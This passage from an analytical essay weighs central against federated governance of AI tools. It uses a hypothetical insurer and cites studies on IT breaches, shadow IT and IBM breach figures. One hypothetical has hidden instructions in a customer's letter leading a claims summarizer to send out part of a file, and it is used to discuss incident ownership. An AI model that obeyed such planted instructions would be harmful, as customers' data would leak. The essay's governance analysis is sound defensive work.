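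The government also changed its software and cut more than half of the advisors' positions at the departments it centralized, so the problems can't be blamed on distance alone. Transfers also complicate the units' case, because neither department has all the information. But the pay process is still relevant to whether a reviewer needs power over the system. The Government of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* shows that departments still review pay before it goes out. To have a change made, however, an employee or manager sends a form to the pay center. If Tarn used AI to turn timesheets into pay, an office manager who knew who had swapped shifts would be the right person to check the exceptions, and would need a quick way to correct them.

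### When a unit judges its own tool

The head of claims knows the work best but also has the most to lose if the tool is bad. A manager who has argued for the tool, paid for it and promised faster settlements may decide that a few poor summaries are normal. The handlers may not report the poor summaries either if the tool saves them an hour a day.

Jensen and Meckling built this problem into their theory. As a decision moves down the hierarchy, the organization loses less to poor information but more to conflicting aims, which they count among "agency costs". The best place for the decision is where the two losses add up to the least. Here are some invented figures for reviewing summaries at Tarn:

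| Reviewer | Yearly loss from poor information | Yearly loss from conflicting aims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Head of claims | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Each handler, for their own files | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |

The handler is closest to the file but not the best reviewer. If the cost of conflicting aims tripled in both lower rows, the central team would be the cheapest choice.

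Units may also be poor judges of some risks. In a study of cloud computing that Klotz and colleagues cite, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them. The head of claims could judge summaries very well and still overlook how the vendor stores them.

Separate units also miss patterns in their tools' errors. Suppose all eight of Tarn's units use tools built on the same model, which drops a crucial fact from one summary in 500, and each unit carefully checks 50 summaries a month. A unit would find one such error every ten months on average and would probably treat it as a fluke. If the units pooled their findings, they would see about eight in the same period.

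Defenders of local choice can reply that the central team also has a stake, since it chose the platform and has to justify the contract. The remedy for self-interest is then to have different people choose a tool and evaluate it. Jensen and Meckling similarly distinguish the right to propose and carry out a decision from the right to approve and monitor it. The claims department could choose and run its own summarizer while a medical adviser who had no part in the purchase checked a sample of its summaries each month. The review *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* describes a framework that calls for third parties to evaluate AI alongside the health system's own governance teams.

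The units could also pool their error reports and still choose their own tools. But someone would have to collect the reports, and a manager who regrets buying a tool has little reason to report its errors. Tarn would probably have to make reporting compulsory, and the units would then no longer run their AI on their own.

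## The case for dividing decisions between the center and the units

If Tarn Mutual makes its units report AI errors but still lets them choose their tools, it has centralized one decision and left another with the units. People who favor federated deployment would ask who should make each decision about AI. They expect some of the answers to differ, so an organization that gives every decision to the center, or every decision to the units, will probably assign some of them wrongly.

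Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue for dividing decisions between the center and the units in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, written after a year-long assessment of a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Several of the researchers work at LVMH, the luxury goods group. They argue that a single review board becomes a bottleneck, while units left alone apply uneven safeguards. Under their framework, the organization sets minimum requirements, including a charter, standard documentation and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses. A central team supplies tools and training, and the units monitor their own models and report incidents. They say the center should "prioritize visibility over control", which means knowing where the organization uses AI and who evaluates it, without prescribing every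 step.

The center can see which AI tools the units use without slowing them down much. The head of claims can register a tool in a few minutes but might wait months for approval, so the center can ask everyone to register their tools and require approval only for uses that could do serious harm.

### Seven tasks at Tarn Mutual

A task belongs at the center if it works only when it covers everybody, or if one unit's slip can harm the others. It belongs in the unit if doing it well takes knowledge of the work that is hard to pass on. Tarn could divide seven tasks on that basis:

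| Task | Who does it | For the claims summarizer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Center | Handlers sign in with their company accounts | A forgotten account in one unit can expose the others |
| Logging | Center | Every request leaves an entry in one log store | Investigators can follow a person or a vendor across units |
| Register of tools | Center | The head of claims enters the tool, its vendor, its data and its owner | After a breach at a vendor, the security team needs a complete list of affected units |
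| Incident reporting | Center | Handlers report bad summaries on a common form | A unit that sees one error cannot see a pattern |
| Choice of use | Unit | Claims summarizes files with AI but writes rejection letters by hand | Claims knows which work is slow and which is delicate |
| Testing | Unit | Handlers try the tool on closed claims | Only someone who knows claims can judge the result |
| Review of outputs | Unit | The handler checks the summary against the file | The handler knows what matters for this customer |

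Handling some tasks centrally also saves engineering work. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) argues that without a shared component, an organization has to build authorization, approvals and data protection separately into each AI agent.

Tarn could copy the testing process of a bank described in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026), which draws on interviews at organizations such as Barclays, Nasdaq and Microsoft. Before the bank used a new lending model, its risk team ran 100 existing client files through it. Relationship managers compared the model's recommendations with their own, and the model team investigated each disagreement, since it might reflect a real pattern or just a quirk in the data. The bank approved the model once it understood the disagreements and kept checking samples after launch.

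At Tarn, the central team could pick the 100 closed claims, so that nobody in claims could choose the easy ones, and the handlers could mark what each summary left out. The test would expose a bad tool but would probably miss a rare fault. If a tool drops a crucial fact from one summary in 500, a test of 100 files has an 82% chance of finding no such error, so Tarn would still need the pooled incident reports.

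Assigning review to the units does not guarantee that they do it. McKinsey's *The state of AI* reports a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people. Among those whose organizations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. The center could set a minimum level of review for each kind of use and ask units to report how much they check.

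That minimum should depend on the risk. At a bank that Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed, a committee records each approved use's risk tier, the controls required for that tier and who may approve changes to the model. The bank built these requirements into its credit approval system, so relationship managers cannot skip them, and exceptions need sign-off from both the business and the risk function. In what Lanzolla and colleagues call adaptive governance, an organization matches controls to the type of system and revises them after incidents. A system needs more controls if it keeps learning after deployment or if many functions depend on it, because its errors then spread further. On this view, Tarn could approve a summarizer for one department after basic checks, but would closely monitor a fraud detector that learned from claims across the company.

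The division is harder to maintain where one side's task affects the other's. The center could use the gateway to move the claims tool to another vendor's model, but the claims unit tested the old one. If the center switched without notice, handlers would rely on summaries that nobody had tested. The center could normally give the unit time to rerun its 100 files first. After a breach at the old vendor there might be no time, and Tarn would have to choose between untested summaries and none.

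### What firms already centralize

Many firms already divide AI work along roughly these lines. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the percentages behind McKinsey's 2024 survey:

| Element of AI deployment | Centralized | Hybrid | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and compliance | 57 | 30 | 13 |
| Data governance | 46 | 39 | 15 |
| AI strategy | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| Roadmap for AI products | 35 | 44 | 21 |
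| Technology talent | 29 | 49 | 22 |

Firms most often centralize risk and data, while the hybrid arrangement is most common for strategy, products and people. The survey did not test whether firms that divide the work this way have fewer incidents. *Strategic Focus*, a report on AI governance by the research firm Verdantix, also finds that federated governance is the most common approach, based on conversations with AI leaders.

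The pharmaceutical company Johnson & Johnson first oversaw its generative AI experiments centrally, then moved responsibility for AI projects to its departments. According to *AI Insights from Big Pharma*, a central board oversaw as many as 900 experiments over about a year, and the company made the change after finding that 10% to 15% of the uses produced about 80% of the value. Its reasons concerned value, so the example shows that a large company can let departments choose how to use AI, but it provides little evidence about oversight.

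### Which arrangements did well in Weill's study

Weill's survey also covered how well each arrangement performed, and the results at first appear unfavorable to shared decisions. Adam Smith, Esq. (2005), a blog about the business of law firms, reported from a conference for technology executives that the federal model was "far and away the least efficient" of the six archetypes and the most likely to produce the worst decisions.

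Weill's article supports a narrower version of this case. Enterprises with poorly rated IT governance typically made decisions federally, and federal decision rights predicted worse ratings for four of the five decisions. Weill attributes this to the larger number of participants, who slow decisions down and give up effectiveness to keep everybody happy.

Application needs were the exception. In two of the three best-rated combinations, they were decided federally, and in the third by a duopoly of IT and business leaders. The poorer performers typically left them to the units alone.

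Tarn's arrangement does badly by this standard because its unit heads choose AI applications, which is feudal, and its AI budget is a federal decision. Defenders of federated deployment can answer that the head of claims chooses from a central list and so is less independent than a feudal lord. But Tarn could also change how it makes both decisions and remain federated. Claims and the IT department could choose the summarizer together, and the executive committee could set the budget after hearing from the units. Most firms in the study separated advice from decisions in this way. More than 80% gathered advice federally on principles, application needs and investment, but far fewer made the decisions federally.

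The best arrangement also depended on what a firm wanted. Weill compared the financial results of 117 listed firms and found these patterns among the leaders:

- The leaders on profit centralized more. Senior business executives decided on principles, architecture and investment, and enforced standards strictly. Application needs were a federal decision.
- The leaders on growth gave the units more freedom. Units often controlled their own IT investments, and some firms had several IT architectures, perhaps one for each unit. They put speed first and integrated systems later.
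- The leaders on asset utilization, meaning the return they earned on their assets, typically used duopolies for all five decisions.

A firm that copied the growth leaders' separate architectures for AI would probably find it harder to keep one log store.

None of these measures concerns safety, so a company could do well on all of them and still leak its customers' files. The governance rating came from chief information officers, who scored how well their firm's governance served cost-effectiveness, asset use, growth and flexibility. They might well prefer duopolies, which guarantee them a place in the decision, to feudal arrangements, which leave them out. The ratings correlated with financial results, but Weill does not claim causation.

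Weill found that the strongest predictor of a good rating was the share of senior managers who could accurately describe how their firm governed IT, which was half in the better-rated firms and under 30% in the others. This probably matters for oversight too, because Tarn's division of tasks would be of little use if the head of claims did not know that the register existed.

### Sorting the hidden tools

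A federated organization also has to decide what to do with tools that units adopted in secret. Research on older shadow systems offers a starting point. Researchers conducted 35 interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, to reconstruct what happened to 27 such systems at organizations based in Germany and Switzerland after the IT department or management discovered them. There were four outcomes:

| Outcome | Systems | Typical conditions | Example |
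|---|---|---|---|
| Phased out | 4 | Technical and social flaws, few users, a task of little importance | A recycling firm's truck computers, which ran on an outdated platform and whose developer went bankrupt |
| Replaced | 11 | Technical and social flaws, but a task that mattered | A reinsurer's slow spreadsheet for calculating damage ratios, which depended on outside consultants |
| Kept, run by IT | 4 | A sound system, many users, an important task, strict IT rules | A bank's system for delivering market data |
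| Kept, run by the unit | 8 | A sound system, an important task, loose IT rules | A reinsurer's disaster simulation, which the IT department lacked the knowledge to maintain |

Technical flaws include outdated software and poor links to other systems. Social flaws concern the people around a system, such as a vendor that may disappear or a sole developer about to retire. The systems that organizations dropped nearly always had both kinds of flaw. Organizations kept six of the eight widely used systems, probably because too much depended on them.

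Trust made some replacements easier. An employee at an IT service company had built a planning database that became chaotic and caused serious planning errors. The company involved the employee in building the replacement instead of assigning blame, and the employee was then willing to share what they knew.

Tarn could turn these findings into a routine for shadow AI:

1. Find out what data the tool has received, and stop any use that is exposing customers.
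2. Ask whether the task matters. If nobody would miss it, end the use.
3. Check for technical and social flaws. Can the tool connect to the gateway? Does the company have a contract with the vendor, and does more than one person understand the setup? If the answers are bad, replace the tool and let its users help choose the new one.
4. If the tool is sound and several units need it, have the center run it. If only one unit needs it, leave it there, enter it in the register and name an owner.

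The handlers' private chatbot accounts would fail at the third step because Tarn has neither a contract nor records. But the task matters, so the claims department would get a summarizer from the list. If the actuaries had quietly set up a model on a company server to check their tables, and two of them maintained it well, they could keep it.

The routine differs from the study in one respect. Units in the study often kept their systems because they had more power than the IT department. At one bank, the IT department wanted more control over a customer system, but marketing blocked the change. The interviews show what organizations did, but nobody measured whether the results were safer. The researchers also could not include systems that people refused to discuss. A chatbot subscription is much easier to replace than a system that a unit spent years building, so Tarn would have less reason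 to keep a doubtful subscription.

### Who answers for shared decisions

Critics of divided control fear that when something goes wrong, each side will think the other was responsible. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found signs of this in the multinational they studied. The group's AI charter applied to every unit, but some units tested their models for fairness and others looked only at performance. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and a unit could deal with an incident without the rest of the group learning from it.

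The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, is an example of how the gap can affect patients. Its staff can use two general chat assistants, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, even for tasks that involve patients' data. In January 2026 the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG, 2026) reported that AI work for health care relied on an informal collaboration between two officials in different offices. Neither office had coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the tools for clinical use, and the department had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks.

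VA OIG's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. According to FedScoop, the department could not identify which records staff had created with AI, so it could not check them for errors. The department agreed with the recommendations, which included adding AI risks to its existing patient safety programs. Both offices were central, though, and the whole department shared the tools, so a single platform can evidently have the same problem.

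Unclear ownership is fairly common. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 chief information security officers in which 15% to 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Respondents to McKinsey's 2024 survey said that, on average, two leaders shared the job. Neither survey separates federated firms from centralized ones, so they cannot show that federation makes the problem worse.

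Defenders reply that an organization can divide decisions without sharing any of them, as long as each has one named owner. At a global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, several teams worked from one fraud alert system, and some alerts went unresolved because no group clearly owned the next step. Customer service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet validated. The bank went through the process step by step and assigned each decision, so everyone knew who had to act. Fraud analysts could close weak alerts, fraud operations escalated confirmed cases, and customer service called clients only after the review.

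McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) offers some support from a survey of about 500 organizations. Those with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. But the scale measures practices rather than incidents, and because governance is one of its five dimensions, naming an owner may itself raise an organization's score. Organizations that take AI risk seriously are also more likely both to assign clear ownership and to score well.

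Named owners will sometimes disagree. Weill describes how UPS handled this. When a business unit wanted technology outside the company's standards, its champion and an IT architect each wrote one page on whether to allow it. If they could not agree, the question went to a committee, then to the chief information officer and finally to the executive committee. UPS kept a list of the exceptions it granted and reviewed it regularly. If Tarn's claims unit wanted a summarizer that could not connect to the gateway, Tarn could use the same procedure and would at least have a record of any exception.

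An incident is harder to assign because it can involve several owners. Suppose hidden instructions in a customer's letter made the summarizer send out part of the file. Claims owns the use of the tool, the security team owns the filter that missed the instructions, and someone else may own the vendor contract. Tarn would need to decide in advance who leads the response and give that person the authority to switch off the tool before the owners agree on who was at fault.

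## Whether central IT decisions go with fewer breaches

Supporters of each arrangement expect it to prevent, or at least catch, more incidents than the others. The most direct test predates generative AI. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) examined 504 US higher-education institutions over four years and found that those with more centralized IT decisions had fewer cybersecurity breaches. Huang's argument for pooling specialists is based on this study.

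Universities are useful for such a comparison because, according to Maryland Smith, they differ in size, ownership and how they weigh efficiency against flexibility. They also suffer many breaches. Higher education accounted for 16.8% of data breaches between 2005 and 2015, second only to health care, at 26.9%.

### How the university study worked

The researchers had 1,278 observations, each covering one university in one year. Universities averaged about two and a half years of data each, so many were missing for part of the period. Only one observation included two breaches, so the researchers were in effect testing whether centralized decisions made a university less likely to report a breach in a given year.

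A university may spend heavily on security right after a breach, so a comparison within the same year would make the spending look like the cause. The researchers therefore avoided same-year predictors. They also checked that their predictors were not too closely correlated to separate their effects. The result held when they excluded 23 observations with unusually few students or data centers, or unusually little IT funding. It also held in a logistic model, which estimates the chance of a breach, and in a survival model, which estimates how long an institution goes without one.

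The association was strongest at public universities, universities that do a lot of research, and universities with a more varied mix of platforms, applications and vendors. It may be stronger at research universities because they hold intellectual property as well as students' financial records, which makes them attractive targets.

The result for varied IT is consistent with having a central team oversee many tools, but it does not show that variety is harmless. *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, by Chu and Cavusoglu, examines enterprise systems, the software that runs core functions such as finance and personnel. Organizations that bought the parts of these systems from fewer vendors had fewer breaches, whether outsiders or insiders caused them. Chu and Cavusoglu think compatible parts are easier to manage. On this evidence, Tarn would do better with a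 central list of two or three AI tools than with eight, though the study does not show that it should use only one.

An earlier version of the university study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), complicates the case for a central team. It found that universities that outsourced their information security were also less likely to have a breach. This result appeared after the researchers corrected for self-selection, the possibility that universities that choose to outsource already differ from the rest. An outside security firm serves many clients, so the advantage may come from access to specialists, wherever they work.

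### How rare a reported breach is

EDUCAUSE, an association for IT in higher education, counted 562 reported breaches at 324 US institutions between 2005 and early 2014 (*Foundations of Information Security*, 2014). About 7% of all institutions had at least one breach, and the overall rate was roughly 1.3 breaches a year per hundred institutions. If the universities in Liu and colleagues' study had breaches at that rate, the 1,278 observations would include only about 17. A sample with many large research universities would include more, but with so few breaches, a few unreported ones could noticeably change the comparison.

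Because breaches are rare, a lower rate also prevents few of them at any one organization. If central decisions cut the yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1% (both figures are invented), a hundred universities would have one fewer breach a year on average, or one fewer per century for each university. Tarn could not tell from five years of its own experience whether centralizing had worked.

### Association or cause

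A university president who worries about security might centralize IT and also require staff training, and the training might be the main reason for fewer breaches. Liu and colleagues had data on factors such as student numbers and IT funding, but leaders' attitudes are much harder to measure.

A university may also centralize its IT because it has just had a breach. If such universities remained more vulnerable than others, centralization would seem less protective than it is. This would weaken the association the researchers found between centralization and fewer breaches, so it cannot explain that association.

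Detection is a more serious complication, because the data include only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. If a hundred universities with centralized IT had four breaches and noticed three, while a hundred with decentralized IT had eight and noticed two, the centralized group would report more breaches despite having half as many. Liu and colleagues found fewer reported breaches under centralized IT, so if centralized universities also detect a larger share of their breaches, their real advantage would be larger than the measured one.

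The opposite distortion is possible if a central office can keep a breach quiet more easily than a dozen departments can. Evidence from companies makes this less likely. Bai, in *The Role of Audit Committee Cyber Risk Oversight in Data Breach Disclosure*, found that among firms that had suffered breaches, those whose audit committee (the part of the board that checks the accounts) also oversaw cyber risk were more likely to disclose a breach in their filings with the US securities regulator, and did so sooner. This is only weak evidence, because a board committee is not a central IT department. On balance, central decisions probably do prevent some breaches, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

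### From IT in general to AI

The breaches in the university study are security failures, so the study offers almost no evidence about errors of content, such as a summary that leaves out a customer's heart condition.

Evidence on IT breaches is more relevant to AI leaks and attacks than to other AI risks, because many attacks on AI systems exploit ordinary IT weaknesses. IBM's yearly breach study (2026) found that the most common causes of breaches involving AI models or applications were compromised plug-ins, applications and APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data), at 27%, and badly configured cloud services, also at 27%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) found similar incident rates for open-source and vendor tools, which suggests that how an organization manages its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. A central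 IT department that already configures cloud services well should be able to do the same for AI.

But the two most expensive kinds of incident exploited the model. Model inversion, in which an attacker works out confidential training data from a model's answers, cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million. The record of the universities' IT offices comes from older kinds of attack, so it is weaker evidence that a central team would be good at stopping attacks on models.

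Central decisions may govern a smaller share of AI use than they did of IT use, even at an organization that officially centralizes everything, because AI is also easier to get without the IT department.

### Studies of hospitals

Research on US hospitals is less consistent. Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021), in *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, followed hospitals over time and found that spending on IT security reduced breaches at less digitalized hospitals but increased them at highly digitalized ones. The highly digitalized hospitals may have used the money to detect breaches they would otherwise have missed, or each new security product may have added complexity to systems that were already hard to manage. Lu and Tanriverdi (2025), in *Effects of Digitalization on Cybersecurity of U.S Hospitals*, call the link between digitalization and breaches "empirically mixed" and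 advise hospitals to adjust their governance and security spending as they become more digital.

These studies examine how much hospitals spend and digitalize, not who makes IT decisions, so they do not contradict the university result. They suggest that a measure that works in one organization can fail in another that relies more on technology. Companies that have put AI into most of their processes may be closer to the highly digitalized hospitals.

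Research on groups of hospitals comes closer to the question of central control. *'Good Complexity' Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, by Gallaga, describes research at the University of Texas by Hüseyin Tanriverdi and colleagues on data analytics platforms shared by a whole hospital group. Tanriverdi acknowledges that such a platform adds complexity at first, but argues that in the long run it reduces more dangerous kinds of complexity by giving structure to previously ad hoc flows of information. He also recommends training users and regulating more carefully who has access to what. Tarn's gateway would have a role similar to the shared platform's for its units' different AI tools.

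Connecting organizations has risks too. Researchers who analyzed five years of data on US hospitals found that breaches increased when hospitals joined exchanges for sharing patient records.

### Systems that units run themselves

Other researchers studied individual systems instead of whole institutions. In 2016 and 2017 they interviewed 29 senior IT managers, mostly at medium and large companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, about systems or groups of systems that business units managed themselves. The managers described 42 cases and judged 29 good and 13 bad. A good case was one whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, so the study covers success in general rather than breaches.

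The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each case meets a few conditions and then looks for combinations of conditions that consistently lead to the same outcome. The method suits a few dozen cases and allows for several combinations that lead to the same outcome, but it cannot measure how much each condition contributes.

They used four conditions:

- Aligned: the organization has approved the system, and the IT department typically shares the work or supplies the infrastructure.
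- Local: the system is specific to one unit, or has few connections to other systems.
- Simple: the system is small or carries little risk.
- Volatile: the system is temporary or experimental.

Three combinations led to good outcomes. Many cases fit more than one of them.

| Combination | Good cases that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and local | 25 of 29 | A unit built its own system for a local customer process and worked with the central security officer |
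| Aligned and simple | 16 of 29 | Units created reports and workflows in a company-wide customer database, with coaching from professionals |
| Local, simple and volatile | 12 of 29 | A unit bought a tablet app for one customer project without telling the IT department |

Only the last combination can include shadow IT, and the evidence for this is thin because 11 of its 12 cases were also aligned. In the twelfth, the unit had asked the IT department for a proposal but found it too slow and expensive. The IT department had planned a customized application fully connected to the company's core system, while the unit needed something that would last as long as the project. Three months later, the IT department discovered that the unit was already using a standard product, which required some manual work but met the unit's needs.

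The same IT manager also described how the head of a business unit hired an outside vendor to build a large system for a core process, partly to avoid discussions about security and guidelines. The project failed after a year and a half and lost several million euros, and the IT department needed another year to repair the system. This case fits the pattern the researchers found. All the bad cases involved unaligned, permanent systems, and such systems consistently turned out badly if they were also organization-wide or simple.

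All 27 aligned cases were good, and 13 of the 15 unaligned ones were bad. This clean split is somewhat suspect because IT managers judged the outcomes, and alignment largely means involving the IT department. The researchers acknowledge that IT managers may be more critical of shadow IT than other people are. When asked for one success and one failure, a manager may well pick as the failure a project that was done without their knowledge. The head of claims might have judged some of the same systems differently.

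If the findings carry over to AI, Tarn's federated arrangement looks sound. A summarizer that the claims department chooses from the central list and runs through the gateway is aligned, and it is also local if only claims uses it. If all eight units adopted it, it would no longer be local and would probably have to count as simple to fit a good combination, which is doubtful for a tool that reads health records. The handler's private chatbot account is simple but unaligned, and handlers use it month after month, so it matches one of the bad combinations.

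The study included only systems that units managed at least in part, so Tarn can use it to help decide which tools to leave with the units, but not to judge whether the IT department would have run the same tools better.

### What IBM's percentages are shares of

The best-known figures on shadow AI come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research organization, interviews people at organizations that have had a breach. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the work and analyzes the data. The reported share for shadow AI rose from 20% in the 2025 edition, which covered 600 organizations, to 43% in the 2026 edition, which covered 602.

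Accounts of that figure differ. In a press release, IBM (2025) stated that one in five organizations "reported a breach due to shadow AI". Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% in the 2026 edition as a share of security incidents. But for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), IBM asked organizations whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. Of these, 20% answered yes, 69% no and 11% were unsure. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the 2026 edition, likewise treats the 43% as a share of the whole sample. The figure is therefore a share of organizations that had a breach, and it does not establish that shadow AI caused the breach.

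Other figures from the same study have different denominators:

| Finding | 2025 | 2026 | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% | All organizations in the sample |
| Had a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% | All organizations in the sample |
| Lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% | 92% | Only those with an AI-related breach |
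| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% | All organizations in the sample |

The 68% describes every firm in the sample, and it combines the 35% that had no policy with the 33% that were still writing one. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, presents it as a share of organizations with an AI-related incident, which could lead readers to think that firms with AI incidents are unusually likely to lack a policy.

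Even with the right denominator, the 43% does not show how risky shadow AI is. That would require knowing how often organizations without a breach have shadow AI incidents too. Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms, of which 600 suffered a breach, and 258 of those 600 (43%) had a shadow AI incident. The breach rates then depend entirely on the other 9,400 firms, which IBM would never interview. Here are three invented possibilities:

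| Firms without a breach that had a shadow AI incident | Breach rate among firms with a shadow AI incident | Breach rate among firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| 43% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 8.3% |

In the first case, shadow AI looks very dangerous. In the second, it makes no difference, and in the third, the firms with shadow AI incidents have fewer breaches. IBM would report 43% in all three cases. The university study could compare breach rates because most of its universities had no breach in a given year.

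Firms without a breach could easily have had shadow AI incidents. Ponemon selected breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records for the 2025 study. A Tarn handler who pasted one customer's file into a private chatbot would have caused a shadow AI incident, but not a breach of that size.

The rise from 20% to 43% is also hard to interpret. Ponemon recruits different organizations each year, matched on characteristics such as industry and size. Its samples are not random, and it warns that margins of error cannot be applied to the results. Employees were also using AI much more, and Verizon found that frequent users tripled in a year. Some of the increase may come from firms checking more carefully. In 2025 only 34% of firms with an AI governance policy regularly checked for unsanctioned AI, or about one in eight of all firms in the sample. Firms that never check will miss incidents, so the true shares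 may well be higher than the reported ones in both years.

A sample made up only of breached organizations can still show which breaches cost more. In 2025, breaches that involved shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches. In 2026, the figures were $5.39 million and $4.99 million. IBM also reports a larger gap of $670,000 for 2025, but that figure compares organizations with a high level of shadow AI to those with little or none. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of shadow AI, since an organization with many unapproved tools may have other weaknesses. In 2025, IBM examined 30 factors that might raise or lower the cost of a breach, including shadow AI, the complexity of security systems and employee training, but not whether a central department or the units made the IT decisions.

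## What each arrangement lets an organization see, and how soon

Breach figures leave out incidents that nobody noticed. To judge which arrangement is more likely to catch them, it helps to separate recording, noticing and acting. An incident is recorded if the AI use leaves a trace the organization can reach. It is noticed when a person or program recognizes that trace as a sign of trouble. Someone with enough authority can then act by stopping the use, limiting the damage or telling the people affected.

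An organization has to record an incident, notice it and act on it, so a weak step limits the value of the others. Suppose Tarn Mutual's staff make 100 serious mistakes with AI in a year (all figures here are invented). The gateway records 90 of them, and the security team notices 18 of those and acts on 15. If Tarn extended the gateway to cover the other ten, the team would notice only two more at the same rate. Doubling the share of recorded mistakes that the team notices would add 18.

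### Four ways to summarize the same file

Tarn's claims handler could have the forty-page customer file summarized on the central platform, with a tool that the claims unit bought, or through a personal chatbot account on either the company laptop or the handler's own phone. This is what Tarn could see in each case:

| Case | User | Prompt | Output | Data sent | Who could raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
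| Central platform | Yes, if staff sign in individually | Only if Tarn stores it | Only if Tarn stores it | Yes, where filters recognize it | The security team, or whoever works with the summary |
| Unit's tool that exports its logs | Yes, if staff sign in individually | If the vendor exports it | If the vendor exports it | Often only the file's name or size | Claims staff, the vendor, or the security team if it reads the export |
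| Personal account on a company laptop | Usually, from the laptop's login | Only with software that inspects it | Rarely | Sometimes, where filters recognize it | The security team if a sensor goes off, or the handler |
| Personal account on the handler's phone | No | No | No | Only if the file left through a company system | The handler, or an outsider such as the customer |

The central platform has the fewest gaps, but several of its cells depend on choices Tarn would have to make. If Tarn kept a log like PayPal's, which leaves out the text, it could count requests and spot an unusual user, but it could not check afterwards whether a summary was right.

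Monitoring services for AI applications can keep a fuller record. Bandara and colleagues describe trace records that show which model answered, which program called it, what the program looked up first, whether software removed personal details from the logged text, and whether anything checked the answer against a quality or safety standard. Some setups also keep the prompt and the answer. The lookup step matters because the handler may type only "summarize this claim" and leave the tool to fetch the forty pages. A log of what people type would then miss nearly all the data that went to the model.

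With the unit's own tool, what the organization can see depends largely on the vendor contract and on how the unit set up its accounts. If all the claims handlers share one login, the log identifies the department but not the person. If the vendor sends its log every night, the security team cannot learn from it about a leak at nine in the morning until the next day, too late to block it. A handler who uses the summary, however, could catch an error in it within the hour. The organization may therefore catch leaks later with the unit's tool than with the central platform, but catch bad summaries just as soon or sooner.

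The handler's traffic from the company laptop to a public chatbot is encrypted, so without extra software Tarn can normally see from its network which site the laptop contacted and how much data it sent, but not what the data was. If Tarn licenses the same chatbot, the site's address may not show whether the handler used the company's account or a private one. Software on the laptop or in the browser can inspect what the handler pastes, but it is better at recognizing a Social Security number, which has a fixed format, than a paragraph about someone's heart condition.

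Tarn may be able to detect the file on its way to the phone. If the handler emails it to a private address, data loss prevention software on the mail system may catch it. If the handler photographs the screen, Tarn has only a record that the handler opened the file, which wouldn't stand out because handlers open files all day. Tarn could read the conversation on the phone only with the handler's cooperation, and would first need a reason to ask.

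### The alerts at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend US federal networks, blocks ChatGPT by default and has sensors to detect uploads. Its employees have an approved alternative in DHSChat, the department's own chatbot, which keeps what they type inside federal networks.

Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director in May 2025 and soon asked for special permission to use ChatGPT. The following January, Politico reported that he had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports, citing four DHS officials, that cybersecurity sensors detected the uploads in August 2025. One official said several alerts went off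 in the first week of that month alone.

CISA gives different dates, saying that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT under a temporary exception that some employees had and stopped in mid-July. According to Hansen, a reporter at the government technology publication MeriTalk, CISA's public affairs director said that he had permission to use it "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited.

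If the officials are right, the sensors worked promptly, but the acting director was still using ChatGPT two or three weeks after the agency says the use ended. If the agency is right, either the alerts in early August came weeks late or the officials misremember when they came. A log of the uploads with times would show which account is right. So would software that ended the exception on a recorded date, because nobody could have used ChatGPT after that date without a new approval. Tarn could easily do the same for its own exceptions.

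On either account, the sensors did not prevent the uploads, but the alerts led senior DHS officials to begin reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken the department's rules. Two officials said that Gottumukkala met senior DHS staff to go over the documents. The department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess any harm. DHS policy requires the department to investigate the cause and effect of such exposures and decide on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance.

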